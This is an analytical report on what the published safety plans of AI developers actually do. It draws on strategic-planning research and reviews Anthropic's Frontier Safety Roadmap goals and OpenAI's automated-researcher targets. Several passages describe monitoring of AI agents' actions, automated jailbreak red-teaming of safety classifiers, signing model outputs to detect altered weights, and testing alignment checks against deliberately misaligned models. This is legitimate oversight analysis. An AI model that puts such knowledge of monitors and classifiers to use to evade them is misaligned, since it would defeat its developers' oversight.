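# What the published long-range plans of AI developers do inside and outside the firm

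## What published AI plans are, and four jobs a plan can do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build advanced AI publish documents about what they intend to do in the coming years. They describe research that should keep their systems under control, protections they will put in place before releasing a dangerous model, and sometimes the date by which they expect to have built a particular kind of AI. In this report, a *published plan* is any public document in which an AI developer says what it intends to do about safety or capability over a year or more.

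Since the 1970s, several researchers who study corporate strategy have argued that formal plans often do less to steer decisions than to inform people, win acceptance from outsiders, help an organisation work out what it wants, or make it hard to back out later. A plan may have done one of these jobs even if the company never does what the plan describes.

### The documents

An *alignment plan* sets out research that should make AI systems behave as their developers intend. OpenAI published an early one, *Our approach to alignment research*, in August 2022. The company proposed to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people judge other models' work, and eventually have AI systems do alignment research. Such a plan mostly describes methods the company hopes will work, and it need not include deadlines.

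A *safety framework* is a policy that links levels of AI capability to the safeguards a developer says it will have in place. A *capability threshold* is the level at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (the oldest), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and they have much the same structure. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability required what Anthropic calls ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Frameworks call for stronger safeguards only if a model reaches a threshold, so dates hardly matter.

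A *safety roadmap* is a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) maintains one called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In October 2026, its goals included a system for investigating attacks automatically, due on 1 January 2027, and broad improvements to the company's security, due on 1 July 2027.

Developers also publish *dated capability goals*, which are targets for what their AI will be able to do by a given date. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Readers can learn from such a goal how long the developer thinks it has for safety work, though the goal contains no safety promise.

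A developer may link one kind of document to another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a section on the roadmap, although the company keeps the dated goals themselves in a separate document. The main documents appeared in this order:

- August 2022: OpenAI publishes its approach to alignment research.
- July 2023: OpenAI announces its Superalignment team, with a four-year deadline and a pledge of computing power.
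- September 2023: Anthropic issues the first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes the first Frontier Safety Framework.
- October 2024 to May 2025: Anthropic revises its policy three times, and the other two companies revise theirs.
- October 2025: OpenAI gives dates for its automated intern and researcher.
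- February 2026: version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect, with a section on the roadmap.
- July 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes effect.

### What strategy researchers think plans are for

In 1988 the management scholar Ann Langley published a study of what formal planning does for organisations. Her findings are usually listed as four roles: public relations, information, group therapy, and direction and control. Langley and Lusiani's *Strategic Planning as Practice* (2025) reviews these findings alongside later work. Public relations means using planning to look legitimate to outsiders. Group therapy is Langley's half-joking name for planning that gives colleagues an occasion to talk to one another. The information role is closest to what Langley and Lusiani call "self-knowledge", in which managers make sense of decisions they have already made.

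Direction and control is the role most people would have guessed, and Langley found a good example in a utility company. The chief executive set the overall goals. Planning staff gathered ideas and information from other managers. Middle managers then had to name initiatives that would meet the goals, and could negotiate only minor changes to the overall parameters.

Besides the utility, Langley drew on a hospital and an arts organisation. Case studies like these can show that a role exists but not how common it is. None of the three organisations had a product whose abilities changed every few months.

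Michael Cohen and James March offered a more sardonic account in a 1974 book about American college presidents. Managing Research Library's online reference entry *plan* summarises their account by way of the organisation theorist Karl Weick, describing plans as symbols, advertisements, games and excuses for interaction. An organisation that is failing, or that cannot tell how it is doing, can use a plan as a symbol to give observers a more flattering impression. A plan is an advertisement when the organisation uses it to attract investors. It is a game because it tests how serious people are about the programmes they advocate, presumably because someone who only half wants a programme will not do the work of writing it up.

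A plan serves as an excuse for interaction when it brings together people who rarely meet to prepare for contingencies five years away. Those contingencies seldom arrive, but while discussing them the planners may change one another's minds about what to do today. Managing Research Library lists several valuable activities that go on under the pretext of planning and says that forecasting is not one of them.

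Lessons from colleges may not fully apply to companies, because college leaders answer to many constituencies and have no agreed measure of success. AI developers are similar in part, since nobody has a good measure of how well aligned a model is, but they also have revenue, investors and a chain of command.

*Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II* (Mintzberg, 1994) separates planning, plans and planners, which people tend to treat as one thing. Planning, the formal procedure, can only do what Mintzberg calls strategic programming, which means working out the consequences of a strategy that somebody already has. Staff put the strategy into explicit words, break it down into programmes and action plans, then rework budgets and objectives to fit. Plans, the resulting documents, serve as tools for communication and control. Planners can find promising strategies that have grown up unnoticed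 somewhere in the organisation, analyse particular questions for busy managers, and provoke everyone else into thinking.

Mintzberg's evidence comes from the research literature, his own case studies and long experience of planning departments. In one case, the founder of a supermarket chain had already decided to expand into shopping centres, and planning settled how many stores to open and when. The example is persuasive, but part of the general conclusion follows from how he defines planning. *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part I* defines it as "formalized procedure to produce articulated result", which excludes a loose discussion of strategy at a mountain retreat. If planning is only the formal part of making strategy, it is not very surprising that the creative part happens elsewhere.

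### Four functions

The three accounts overlap enough that they can be combined into four jobs a plan can do. *Communication* is giving people inside or outside the firm information they use to coordinate or make decisions. *Legitimation* is making the firm acceptable to outsiders, whether or not it carries out the plan. *Exploration* is finding out what to do by writing down options and assumptions and revising them. *Commitment* is making it harder for the firm to act otherwise later.

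| Function | Langley | Cohen and March | Mintzberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Information; group therapy | Excuses for interaction, in part | Plans as media of communication |
| Legitimation | Public relations | Symbols; advertisements | "Planning for show" |
| Exploration | Self-knowledge; group therapy, in part | Excuses for interaction | Planners as finders, analysts and catalysts |
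| Commitment | Direction and control, in part | Games, loosely | Plans as devices for control |

The fit is best for legitimation, which Mintzberg usefully distinguishes from communication. A firm that tells financiers, suppliers or government agencies about the substance of its plan, so that they can help carry it out, is communicating with them. A firm that plans because planning looks good is seeking legitimation, even though it may publish the same document.

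Exploration fits less well. Mintzberg assigns it to people and doubts that any formal procedure can do it, so anyone who thinks a published research plan helps a lab learn disagrees with him, at least in part.

Commitment has two meanings in this literature. *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013) reviews 117 articles and maps what planning produces in the short run, including communication, legitimation and commitment. The map also includes "planned emergence", in which local units work out strategies that the planning system then coordinates. This is its nearest equivalent to exploration. By commitment, the paper means that staff understand the strategy and believe in it. The table instead uses Mintzberg's meaning. He wrote that plans "may not engender human commitment, but they do commit organizations". Once planners have fitted thousands of figures together, changing one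 means changing the rest, so people resist changes.

Control also differs from commitment. A chief executive can use a plan to control a department and then drop the plan on a whim. A plan commits the firm only if the firm's own leaders would be worse off for dropping it.

### How to tell which job a plan is doing

Outsiders can seldom tell why a company published a plan, but they can see some of what happened afterwards, and each of the four jobs should leave different evidence.

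For communication, the test is whose behaviour changes because they read the plan. A team that would have done the same work anyway has learned nothing from it. A plan can communicate a great deal to one team and nothing to another. Langley and Lusiani describe a study of an arts organisation in which employees read one strategic plan in four different ways. Staff responsible for implementing it used it to organise other people's work, and some colleagues used it to decide on and justify their own actions. Others took from it only a general sense of the organisation's values, and a fourth group dismissed it as irrelevant or old news.

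The test for legitimation is whether customers, officials or critics still treat a company as responsible after it has failed to do what it promised. If they do, the promise was enough for them. Vague wording makes this test hard to apply, because nobody can say whether the company delivered. The same arts organisation had an ambiguous plan, which helped at first because people with different aims could all support it. Later their interpretations conflicted, and there was not enough money for everything the plan seemed to allow.

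A plan meant for exploration should be judged by whether findings change it and whether the developer explains the changes. If a plan never changes in a fast-moving field, people are probably not learning much from it. The developer may still be learning when it changes a plan without explanation, but outsiders can't tell whether the changes reflect learning or drift. Anthropic's roadmap comes with a dated log of changes and explanations, which at least gives outsiders a basis for judging.

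The test for commitment is *what does it cost to deviate?* The cost may be money, legal liability, the departure of staff or the loss of a customer. It also matters who can waive it. A company that can rewrite its own policy can often lower the price of breaking it, unless somebody else has a say. (Anthropic (2026) took a step in that direction in April, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, the power to request external review of the company's risk reports.)

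### An invented example: monitoring by 1 October

Suppose a lab announces in January that by 1 October it will run a system that records every action its AI agents take on company computers and flags the suspicious ones. Anthropic has set itself a similar goal of "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development.

In the spring, the engineers who run the lab's computers postpone another project to install the logging software. A bank mentions the promise in its paperwork when it decides to buy the lab's models. In June the engineers discover that the system flags 4,000 actions a day, but the reviewers can look at only 200. The lab rewrites the goal so that people see only the most suspicious 5 per cent, and publishes the change and the numbers. On 1 October the system covers seven of the lab's ten computing clusters. The lab moves the deadline to March and gives no reason. In November the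 bank renews its contract without asking about any of this.

The promise passes the communication test for the engineers if they moved the logging work forward because of the published goal. If their manager had already told them to do so in December, the document added nothing. Someone with access could check by comparing the team's schedule before and after the announcement.

The bank is harder to classify. It read the promise and acted on it, so when it bought, the promise looked like communication too. The renewal in November points towards legitimation, because a customer that needed the monitoring to protect itself would have asked about the three missing clusters. But this evidence is weak, since the bank may have thought seven clusters out of ten was good enough. A renewal after the lab had built nothing would be stronger evidence.

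The lab passed the exploration test in June, when it found a problem, changed the goal and explained why. It failed in October, when it moved a date without giving a reason, so readers learned only that the work was late.

To see when a plan works as a commitment, suppose the bank's contract lets it withhold $2 million if the system is late, and that finishing on time would have meant pulling engineers off a product launch worth $10 million. Deviating then costs far less than complying, and the lab will deviate if money is all it cares about. In general, a promise binds only when *pC* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what the firm gains by breaking it, *C* is the penalty and *p* is the chance that anyone notices and enforces it. Here the expected penalty is $1 million if the chance of enforcement is 50%, and close to zero if the bank never asks about the system. The lab could have made a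 much stronger promise by blocking training runs on unmonitored clusters and letting only an independent board lift the block.

The example also shows that two of the functions conflict, because a plan that is good for exploring is usually easy to change and so does little to commit the firm. The lab could easily revise its goal in June. Had it owed $50 million for any departure from the original wording, it might have kept its promise and gone on sending reviewers 4,000 alerts a day, even though it would have caught less that way.

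### The view that plans mainly direct action

The older and simpler view is that plans exist to get things done. The first writers on corporate strategy, such as Igor Ansoff in the 1960s, treated formal planning as the way a firm should choose its course and follow it. Armstrong (1982), in *The value of formal planning for strategic decisions*, defended a version of this view. A firm that plans formally sets explicit objectives, generates and compares strategies, and monitors the results. Formal planning did better in 10 of the 15 comparisons he reviewed and informal planning in two, although later work on planning and performance gave more mixed results.

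On this view, the invented lab's promise matters because it gives engineers an objective and managers something to check, and any reassurance to the bank is a by-product. AI developers describe their own plans similarly. Anthropic says it wants its roadmap to act as a "forcing function", meaning a deadline or requirement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone.

Many managers doubt the value of strategic planning. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Value of Strategic Planning* quotes one who said of the annual exercise, "We pretend to make strategy and they pretend to follow it." Wolf and Floyd cite a large survey in which only 11 per cent of managers were satisfied with the results of strategic planning. But a dissatisfied manager may work for a firm that follows its plans too closely, so neither the quotation nor the survey is much evidence of whether firms follow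 their plans.

There is surprisingly little evidence about whether organisations act on their plans. Langley and Lusiani call the relation between plans and later action one of the least studied areas of strategic management. They note that even researchers who measured the effect of planning on performance paid very little attention to whether anyone had carried out the plans. So the view that plans direct action is mostly untested and has not been refuted.

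A company may do what its plan said for reasons other than the plan. The supermarket chain Mintzberg studied opened stores according to plan, but the founder had decided to open them before the planning began. Similarly, an AI developer that promises a safeguard it has already half built will probably deliver it, but the promise will have contributed little. A plan's influence is clearest when the plan came first, the company later had a good reason to do something else, and it kept to the plan anyway.

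## How a public roadmap coordinates work inside a lab

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good test of whether a published plan changes what people inside a lab do, because its goals have dates and the company keeps their original wording after closing them. Anthropic introduced the roadmap in February 2026, when it overhauled its policy and dropped an implied promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. The roadmap started with eight goals, and by late October the company had closed five, some more convincingly than others.

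### Why a public goal might move work

Anthropic gives coordination as its first reason for publishing its goals. Many of the goals require people from several departments, with different managers, to work together, and the company hopes that stating the goals in public will help them do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the work takes collaboration "and in some cases sacrifices" from several parts of the company, and that it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

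Anthropic believes its scaling policy has already served as a forcing function, and cites its ASL-3 safeguards as the example. Some of these safeguards are meant to stop people from using the models to help make biological weapons. Researchers have to train classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Engineers have to fit the classifiers into the live product without making it slow or expensive. Somebody has to handle customers whose legitimate requests get blocked and decide which of them deserve an exemption. Any other company that offers the models has to run the same checks. If one of these groups treats its share of the work as optional, the whole defence may fail.

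A hypothetical example shows why this is hard. Suppose a safeguard needs eight teams, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of delivering its part on time. All eight will then deliver on time only 43 per cent of the time. Making one team perfectly reliable raises that to 48 per cent, but raising every team to 98 per cent raises it to 85 per cent. Improving every team a little therefore helps far more than perfecting one, and setting a goal that the whole company knows about takes little effort and encourages every team to improve.

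A public roadmap moves work forward partly by setting priorities between teams. A security manager and a product manager may each be right about what is urgent for their own team, and neither can overrule the other. A goal that the leadership has already announced settles some of those arguments in advance. An engineer who needs three weeks of another team's time can also cite the roadmap, which is more persuasive than her own opinion that the project matters. If the other team still doesn't help and the work is late, everyone can see that the published date has passed.

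An internal memo could do most of what a public roadmap does to coordinate work inside a lab. Publication mainly adds the prospect of embarrassment if the lab misses a date, since outsiders know the date too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

Anthropic's staff work from a fuller version of the roadmap than the public sees. The company removes some details from the public version to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full text to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees are therefore better placed than the public to notice a failure the company hasn't announced. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of the scaling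 policy, and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Missing a roadmap goal probably isn't a breach, because the policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but failing to report on a missed goal might be, because the policy also requires the company to keep the roadmap up to date and give progress updates.

Shared goals may not produce cooperation by themselves. In *The practice and process of delivering integration through strategic planning*, Jarzabkowski and Balogun studied a multinational that used strategic planning to integrate its business units. They argue that bringing people into the same process is unlikely to be enough, because the units want different things, and that integration comes only from active negotiation and compromise. If the same is true of AI labs, a roadmap helps by strengthening one manager's position, but the two managers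 still have to negotiate.

### What happened to the February goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive page, preserves the wording of each closed goal, its target date and, in most cases, how confident the company was of meeting it. In the table, red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and a bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave.

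| Goal as set in February 2026 | Target date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention: write an internal report, then publish a new goal or announce that there will be none | 1 April 2026 | None | Anthropic finished the report on 29 March and decided on 5 May not to set a new goal |
| "Moonshot" security: choose and begin one to three ambitious projects | 1 April 2026 | Two dated projects replaced the goal in April; the first phase of one then moved from 15 May to 30 September | Anthropic logged the launch on 2 April and judged both projects "broadly achieved", leaving physical security aside |
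| Policy: publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Anthropic logged it as met on 8 July and added two new policy goals on 19 October |
| Claude's constitution: keep it public and current, check training data against it, assess models' alignment | 1 October 2026 | New wording in July on when the public text must change | Anthropic carried out most of it, then retired the goal on 19 October with no new alignment goal |
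| Red-teaming: find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug-bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | None | Anthropic completed it on 6 October |

### Goals met

The data-retention report is the clearest success but probably the least informative. Some customers have "zero data retention" terms, which reassure them that sensitive information is safe but make it harder for Anthropic to spot misuse. Anthropic wanted better principles for deciding who gets these terms, so it gave itself six weeks to write a report. It was "highly confident" of finishing on time and finished three days early. It was just as confident about choosing the moonshot projects, which had the same deadline. Since Anthropic was almost sure it would meet both goals within six weeks, it had presumably already arranged for someone to do the work when it set them.

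The policy roadmap also tested coordination, but only modestly, because a proposal for policymakers involves far fewer departments than a security overhaul. Anthropic considers its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil the goal. The archive lists the completion date only as "by July 8th", so the framework may have been up to a week late. Anthropic said at the time that it would set another policy goal, but took more than three months to do so.

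Red-teaming was harder, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in February because it was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict. Its staff built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. They tested eight bounty questions on each of three generations of classifiers, and the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

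That is an impressive result, although the comparison is a little narrower than the original goal. In February the goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used only the biological ones. The official test also required Anthropic to judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. It decided that they were, and plans to publish a longer account.

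It's less clear that the deadline mattered much, because the team finished almost three months early and so wasn't rushing to meet it. The public goal may have helped the team get staff and computing power, or AI models may have become better at attacking classifiers over the summer, which would have made the job easier regardless of the roadmap.

### Goals moved and redefined

The moonshots, which are experiments in defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, are better evidence because Anthropic had a reason to do something else and explained what it did. The company listed seven candidates in February, left itself free to pick others, and began two projects. One, from the list, was a small mock-up of how its research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The other, added later, was *provable inference*, a way of signing a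 model's outputs so that anyone can check which weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) produced them. That would make it easier to catch attackers who secretly altered a model.

The first phase of the mock-up, an inventory of components with a preliminary look at costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September to free resources for another roadmap goal, "Leveling up across the board", a set of many smaller security improvements due by July 2027. It expected the resources to do more for safety there.

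This is the clearest case of the roadmap ranking work across teams. But both projects were safety projects, and the hard problem Anthropic describes in its policy is getting safety work done when it conflicts with commercial priorities. The log entries up to October include no case of a product launch or training run giving way to a roadmap goal. Such cases may have gone unreported, since a company has reasons not to publicise them.

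In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the mock-up project. Staff had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity. They had also drawn up the inventory and begun putting the controls into production. They had not focused on physical security, and Anthropic's only explanation is that this was "in favor of other work". So the company met a narrower goal than it had described. On the same day it added the physical security of data centres to the "Leveling up" goal, as its own data-centre construction grew. That may cover some of what the mock-up left out, though protecting a data centre is different from protecting a research office.

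The signing project went further, producing a prototype that runs on Anthropic's production systems. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes between models and other software inside the company. The signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless glitch. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it decided that the old name suggested too narrow a method. Outsiders can examine some of the work in a research post linked from Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

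Anthropic reports completing both projects on 30 September, the exact target date. The deadline may have driven the work, or the teams may have stopped on that date and written up whatever they had. The signatures on internal traffic are the best evidence for the first explanation, because they required a change to live systems that a team could hardly have improvised in the last week.

### Goals dropped

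Anthropic dropped data retention from the roadmap about five weeks after finishing the report. It had promised to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't, and on 5 May it announced that it wouldn't. It explained that it was starting a major project to improve retention practices for certain future models, and that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". So the company regards a public date as one source of pressure among several, and does without it when it thinks the others are strong enough. That is reasonable from inside the company, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the project is on time.

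The constitution goal ended less cleanly. In February Anthropic promised to keep the published constitution consistent with the one it trains on, and to check a representative sample of training data against it. It also promised to assess its models' behaviour using both ordinary tests and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). It would "thoroughly red-team" its own arguments that the models were aligned, probably by building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether its assessments detected them.

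In July, Anthropic changed its promise about publishing updates to its constitution. The company had promised to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it also gives the company more time to publish whenever months pass between rewriting the constitution and deploying a model trained on it.

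Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the target date. It had kept the constitution current and included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It had also tested its alignment arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later re-run on a sample found nothing either.

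Stopping the data check is easy to defend, because staff tried it and found that it added nothing. However, the check was only meant to find inconsistencies that Claude could detect, and existing reviews might miss the same problems that Claude misses. The shortfall in red-teaming is harder to excuse, and Anthropic admits it without giving a reason. The roadmap should have acted as a forcing function here, since the goal was public, the date had arrived and part of the work was thinner than planned. If it had put real pressure on Anthropic, the company would probably have set a new date for the rest.

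Anthropic is considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and it may come up with better ones. In the roadmap's introduction, the company promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot execute them, but it hasn't given a reason for the shortfall, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. Alignment is one of the roadmap's four areas, and the only promise left in that area is to keep the public constitution current. The scaling policy still includes a commitment to systematic alignment assessments once AI can automate research, but with no calendar date.

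### Goals still open

Five goals were open after the October changes:

- 15 December 2026: a policy proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators embedded in AI companies.
- 1 January 2027: a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products.
- 1 January 2027: the "eyes on everything" goal, meaning central records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.
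- 15 January 2027: a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development.
- 1 July 2027: "a strong majority" of the improvements on the "Leveling up" list.

Anthropic had logged no further changes by 24 November. When it updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version of the scaling policy was still the latest.

Anthropic's goal for a framework on pace would be difficult to miss, because the company can meet it either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since suggested principles for legislation on both embedded evaluators and the pace of development, which he calls an "early outline". The evaluator goal requires more than that, including how to fund evaluators and protect their independence, so it would be generous to count the essay alone as meeting it.

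The company also set a looser deadline for the roadmap as a whole. In February it thought AI might be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. That point may be arriving early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. By then it had finished the moonshots, the policy roadmap and the red-teaming system. The attack-investigation and monitoring goals were still open, and the alignment goal no longer existed.

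Whether that amounts to "most" depends on how one counts the alignment work. Anthropic had not missed the dates for monitoring or attack investigations, which were still seven weeks away. But teams can meet their deadlines and still fall behind the models' progress. No roadmap goal had called for a pause, but Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

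### How staff discussion changes the text

Research on how organisations write plans suggests that influence runs both ways between a published goal and the people who must meet it, whereas the idea of a forcing function suggests that it runs only from the goal to the people. Spee and Jarzabkowski's *Strategic planning as communicative process* is an in-depth case study of a formal planning process built around a written strategy document. It describes the process as a cycle of talk and text, using two ideas from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur.

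*Decontextualisation* happens when somebody writes down the results of a discussion, and the text no longer shows who was speaking or what problem they had in mind. *Recontextualisation* happens when someone reads the text and works out what it means for their own situation. Readers in different departments will interpret it differently. They talk about it, somebody amends the document, and the next discussion starts from the amended version.

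In his doctoral thesis, *Strategic planning as communicative process*, Spee (2009) found that repeatedly amending the plan made it more specific and settled which terms people used. The later journal article of the same title (2011) adds that such texts gain authority over time and that, as they do, power relationships become part of them. This helps explain why the engineer cites the roadmap to another team. An early draft is only one group's opinion, but a text that several departments have argued over and accepted is much harder to dismiss. The same process favours whoever had the most say over the wording.

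The moonshot goal went through several such rounds. In February it was a list of seven possibilities, and by April it was two projects with dates, one of them new. In May Anthropic wrote that "initial discussions" had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years. By October, after staff had built prototypes, it planned to deploy inference systems (the ones that run finished models) in isolated environments "in the near future". Those systems are only part of what the company would have to isolate, but its view had clearly changed. The change from "provable inference" to "inference verification" looks like the settling of terms that Spee describes. The July change to the constitution goal may have begun similarly, when someone asked what counted as an internal update.

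Outsiders can read the roadmap but have to guess at the discussions behind it. The change log offers one clue. Anthropic mostly rewrote goals that were close to their deadlines, and it has recorded no change to the monitoring and attack-investigation goals, both due on 1 January. Perhaps staff wrote those two well enough the first time. Or people may not argue seriously about what a goal means until they are about to be judged on it, in which case deadlines prompt them to discuss the goal as well as work on it.

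### Who grades the roadmap

The obvious objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, as Williams and Freund point out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects the roadmap to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but notes that the company can change the contents at any time, so relying on it means trusting Anthropic.

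The archive gives the critics some evidence. It lists the moonshots as "Completed", and readers have to open the update to learn that staff left physical security aside. A company that picks its own goals can also always include a few easy ones, and two of the eight original goals were due within six weeks, with Anthropic highly confident of both.

Williams and Freund, however, think that concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic and how much progress it has made. The archive supports this. Anyone can find the missing physical security, the narrower red-teaming comparison and the shortfall in alignment testing by checking the company's February wording against its October account. If Anthropic had overwritten the old page, nobody could have checked. It is less clear how many people do check. For almost three months, until 29 July, the roadmap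 gave one of the moonshot deadlines as 15 September instead of 30 September. Anthropic then corrected this as a typo.

Comparing texts can only catch a mismatch between two things Anthropic wrote. Someone with access has to check whether the red-teaming system really beat the bounty hunters and how closely the mock-up resembled extreme security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done this kind of check on another part of Anthropic's safety reporting. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, METR also thought the public version understated how much AI research had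 sped up. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose any redactions.

The log contains no mention of an outside reviewer for any of the five closed goals, but that may change soon. Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to publish risk reports once AI can automate research. The reports must cover the status of the moonshots, the monitoring, the alignment assessments and the internal red-teaming, and at least one disinterested outside party must review them. The company's filing of 10 November means it now considers the research-automation threshold met, and it has promised further reports. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

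A reviewer can find that a team fell short but can't give it more engineers. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. That commitment would make it harder to move people from a safety project to a product launch. But it might also have kept people on the security mock-up in May, even though Anthropic thought they would do more good elsewhere.

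## What plans tell rivals, recruits, investors and governments

An Anthropic employee can read the full roadmap and ask a colleague how the monitoring project is going. A customer, a job applicant or a senator has little beyond the public text, which the company wrote knowing they would read it. They should treat a plan as evidence of how careful the company is only if a less careful company would have published something different.

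### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make and nobody can enforce it. Any lab can announce that it takes safety seriously, so the announcement doesn't help readers tell labs apart. A *costly signal* is an action that is worth its cost to an honest sender but not to a dishonest one. An expensive action doesn't qualify if it costs every lab the same, because it then shows outsiders only that the lab has money.

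Suppose a bank offers business worth $30 million in profit to any lab that promises to have a certain safeguard working by 1 October. A careful lab that has already built most of it needs to spend another $10 million, while a hasty lab would need to spend $50 million. The bank can't tell which lab is which. As before, the expected penalty is the full penalty times the chance of enforcement.

| Expected penalty | Careful lab's best choice | Hasty lab's best choice | What the promise tells the bank |
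|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Promise, with no financial reason to deliver (gains $30m) | The same (gains $30m) | Nothing |
| $20m | Promise and deliver (gains $20m) | Promise and break it (gains $10m) | Nothing |
| $40m | Promise and deliver (gains $20m) | Stay silent (gains $0) | The lab is careful |

A $20 million penalty gives the careful lab a reason to keep its promise, but the bank still learns nothing from the promise because both labs make it. The hasty lab will decline to make it only if the expected penalty is more than the $30 million it stands to gain. If the full penalty is $100 million, the chance of enforcement has to exceed 30 per cent.

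A real promise usually gives the bank some evidence that a lab is careful, but not proof. If the bank thinks half of all labs are careful, and that every careful lab and half of the hasty ones would make the promise, hearing it should raise the bank's estimate that the lab is careful from 50 to 67 per cent.

A promise to finish a half-built safeguard does little as a commitment, but it can be an excellent signal, because the work already done makes the promise much easier for that lab to keep than for a lab that hasn't started.

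Talk can be informative even when nothing binds the speaker to it. The finance paper *Managerial incentives for attracting attention* says managers can make "soft" information credible to investors either by taking on explicit costs, such as debt or dividends, or by simply talking. Talk is believable when the speaker and the listener both want the listener to be correctly informed. A lab gains little by misleading applicants about what they will work on, because the disappointed ones will leave, but it may benefit greatly if a regulator believes its models are safer than they are.

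### Evidence from chief executives' strategy talks

The best evidence on whether outsiders dismiss plans as empty talk comes from ordinary companies. In *Cheap talk?*, Whittington, Yakis-Douglas and Ahn (2016) studied how investors react when a chief executive publicly presents the company's overall strategy. If investors thought these presentations were empty, share prices shouldn't move much. The researchers expected the presentations to matter more when investors knew less about the speaker, so they compared several types of new chief executive.

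When new chief executives presented their strategies, one group saw a share-price gain of 12.4 per cent. Palmquist's *How Strategy Talk Creates Value* reports that executives who came from outside the company or lacked experience had the most to gain, and that earlier presentations had stronger effects. Yet only 40 per cent of new chief executives presented a strategy in their first 200 days, and the outsiders and the inexperienced were the least likely to present early.

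Whittington and colleagues suggest that new chief executives should pay more attention to these presentations. That may be good advice, but executives choose whether to present. If those with good strategies were more willing to do so, investors might have responded much less favorably to the others. A rise in the share price also shows only that investors believed the presentation, and the company may not have done what its chief executive described.

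The executives in the study were speaking to stock-market investors, who can sue over misleading statements, so they had some reason to be accurate. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly published safety plans while privately owned. The finding about unfamiliar speakers probably still applies, so outsiders should learn more from an unknown lab's first safety plan than from another revision by a lab they have watched for years.

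### OpenAI's dated research goals

OpenAI's goals for automating its own research were easy to announce, but anyone could check the first one eleven months later. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Because he only called these outcomes plausible, missing one wouldn't have proved him wrong. But he also called the goals the "core thrust of our research program", and OpenAI's staff would have known if they were working on something else.

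On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had built the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company offered several measurements:

- By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the humans' working time.
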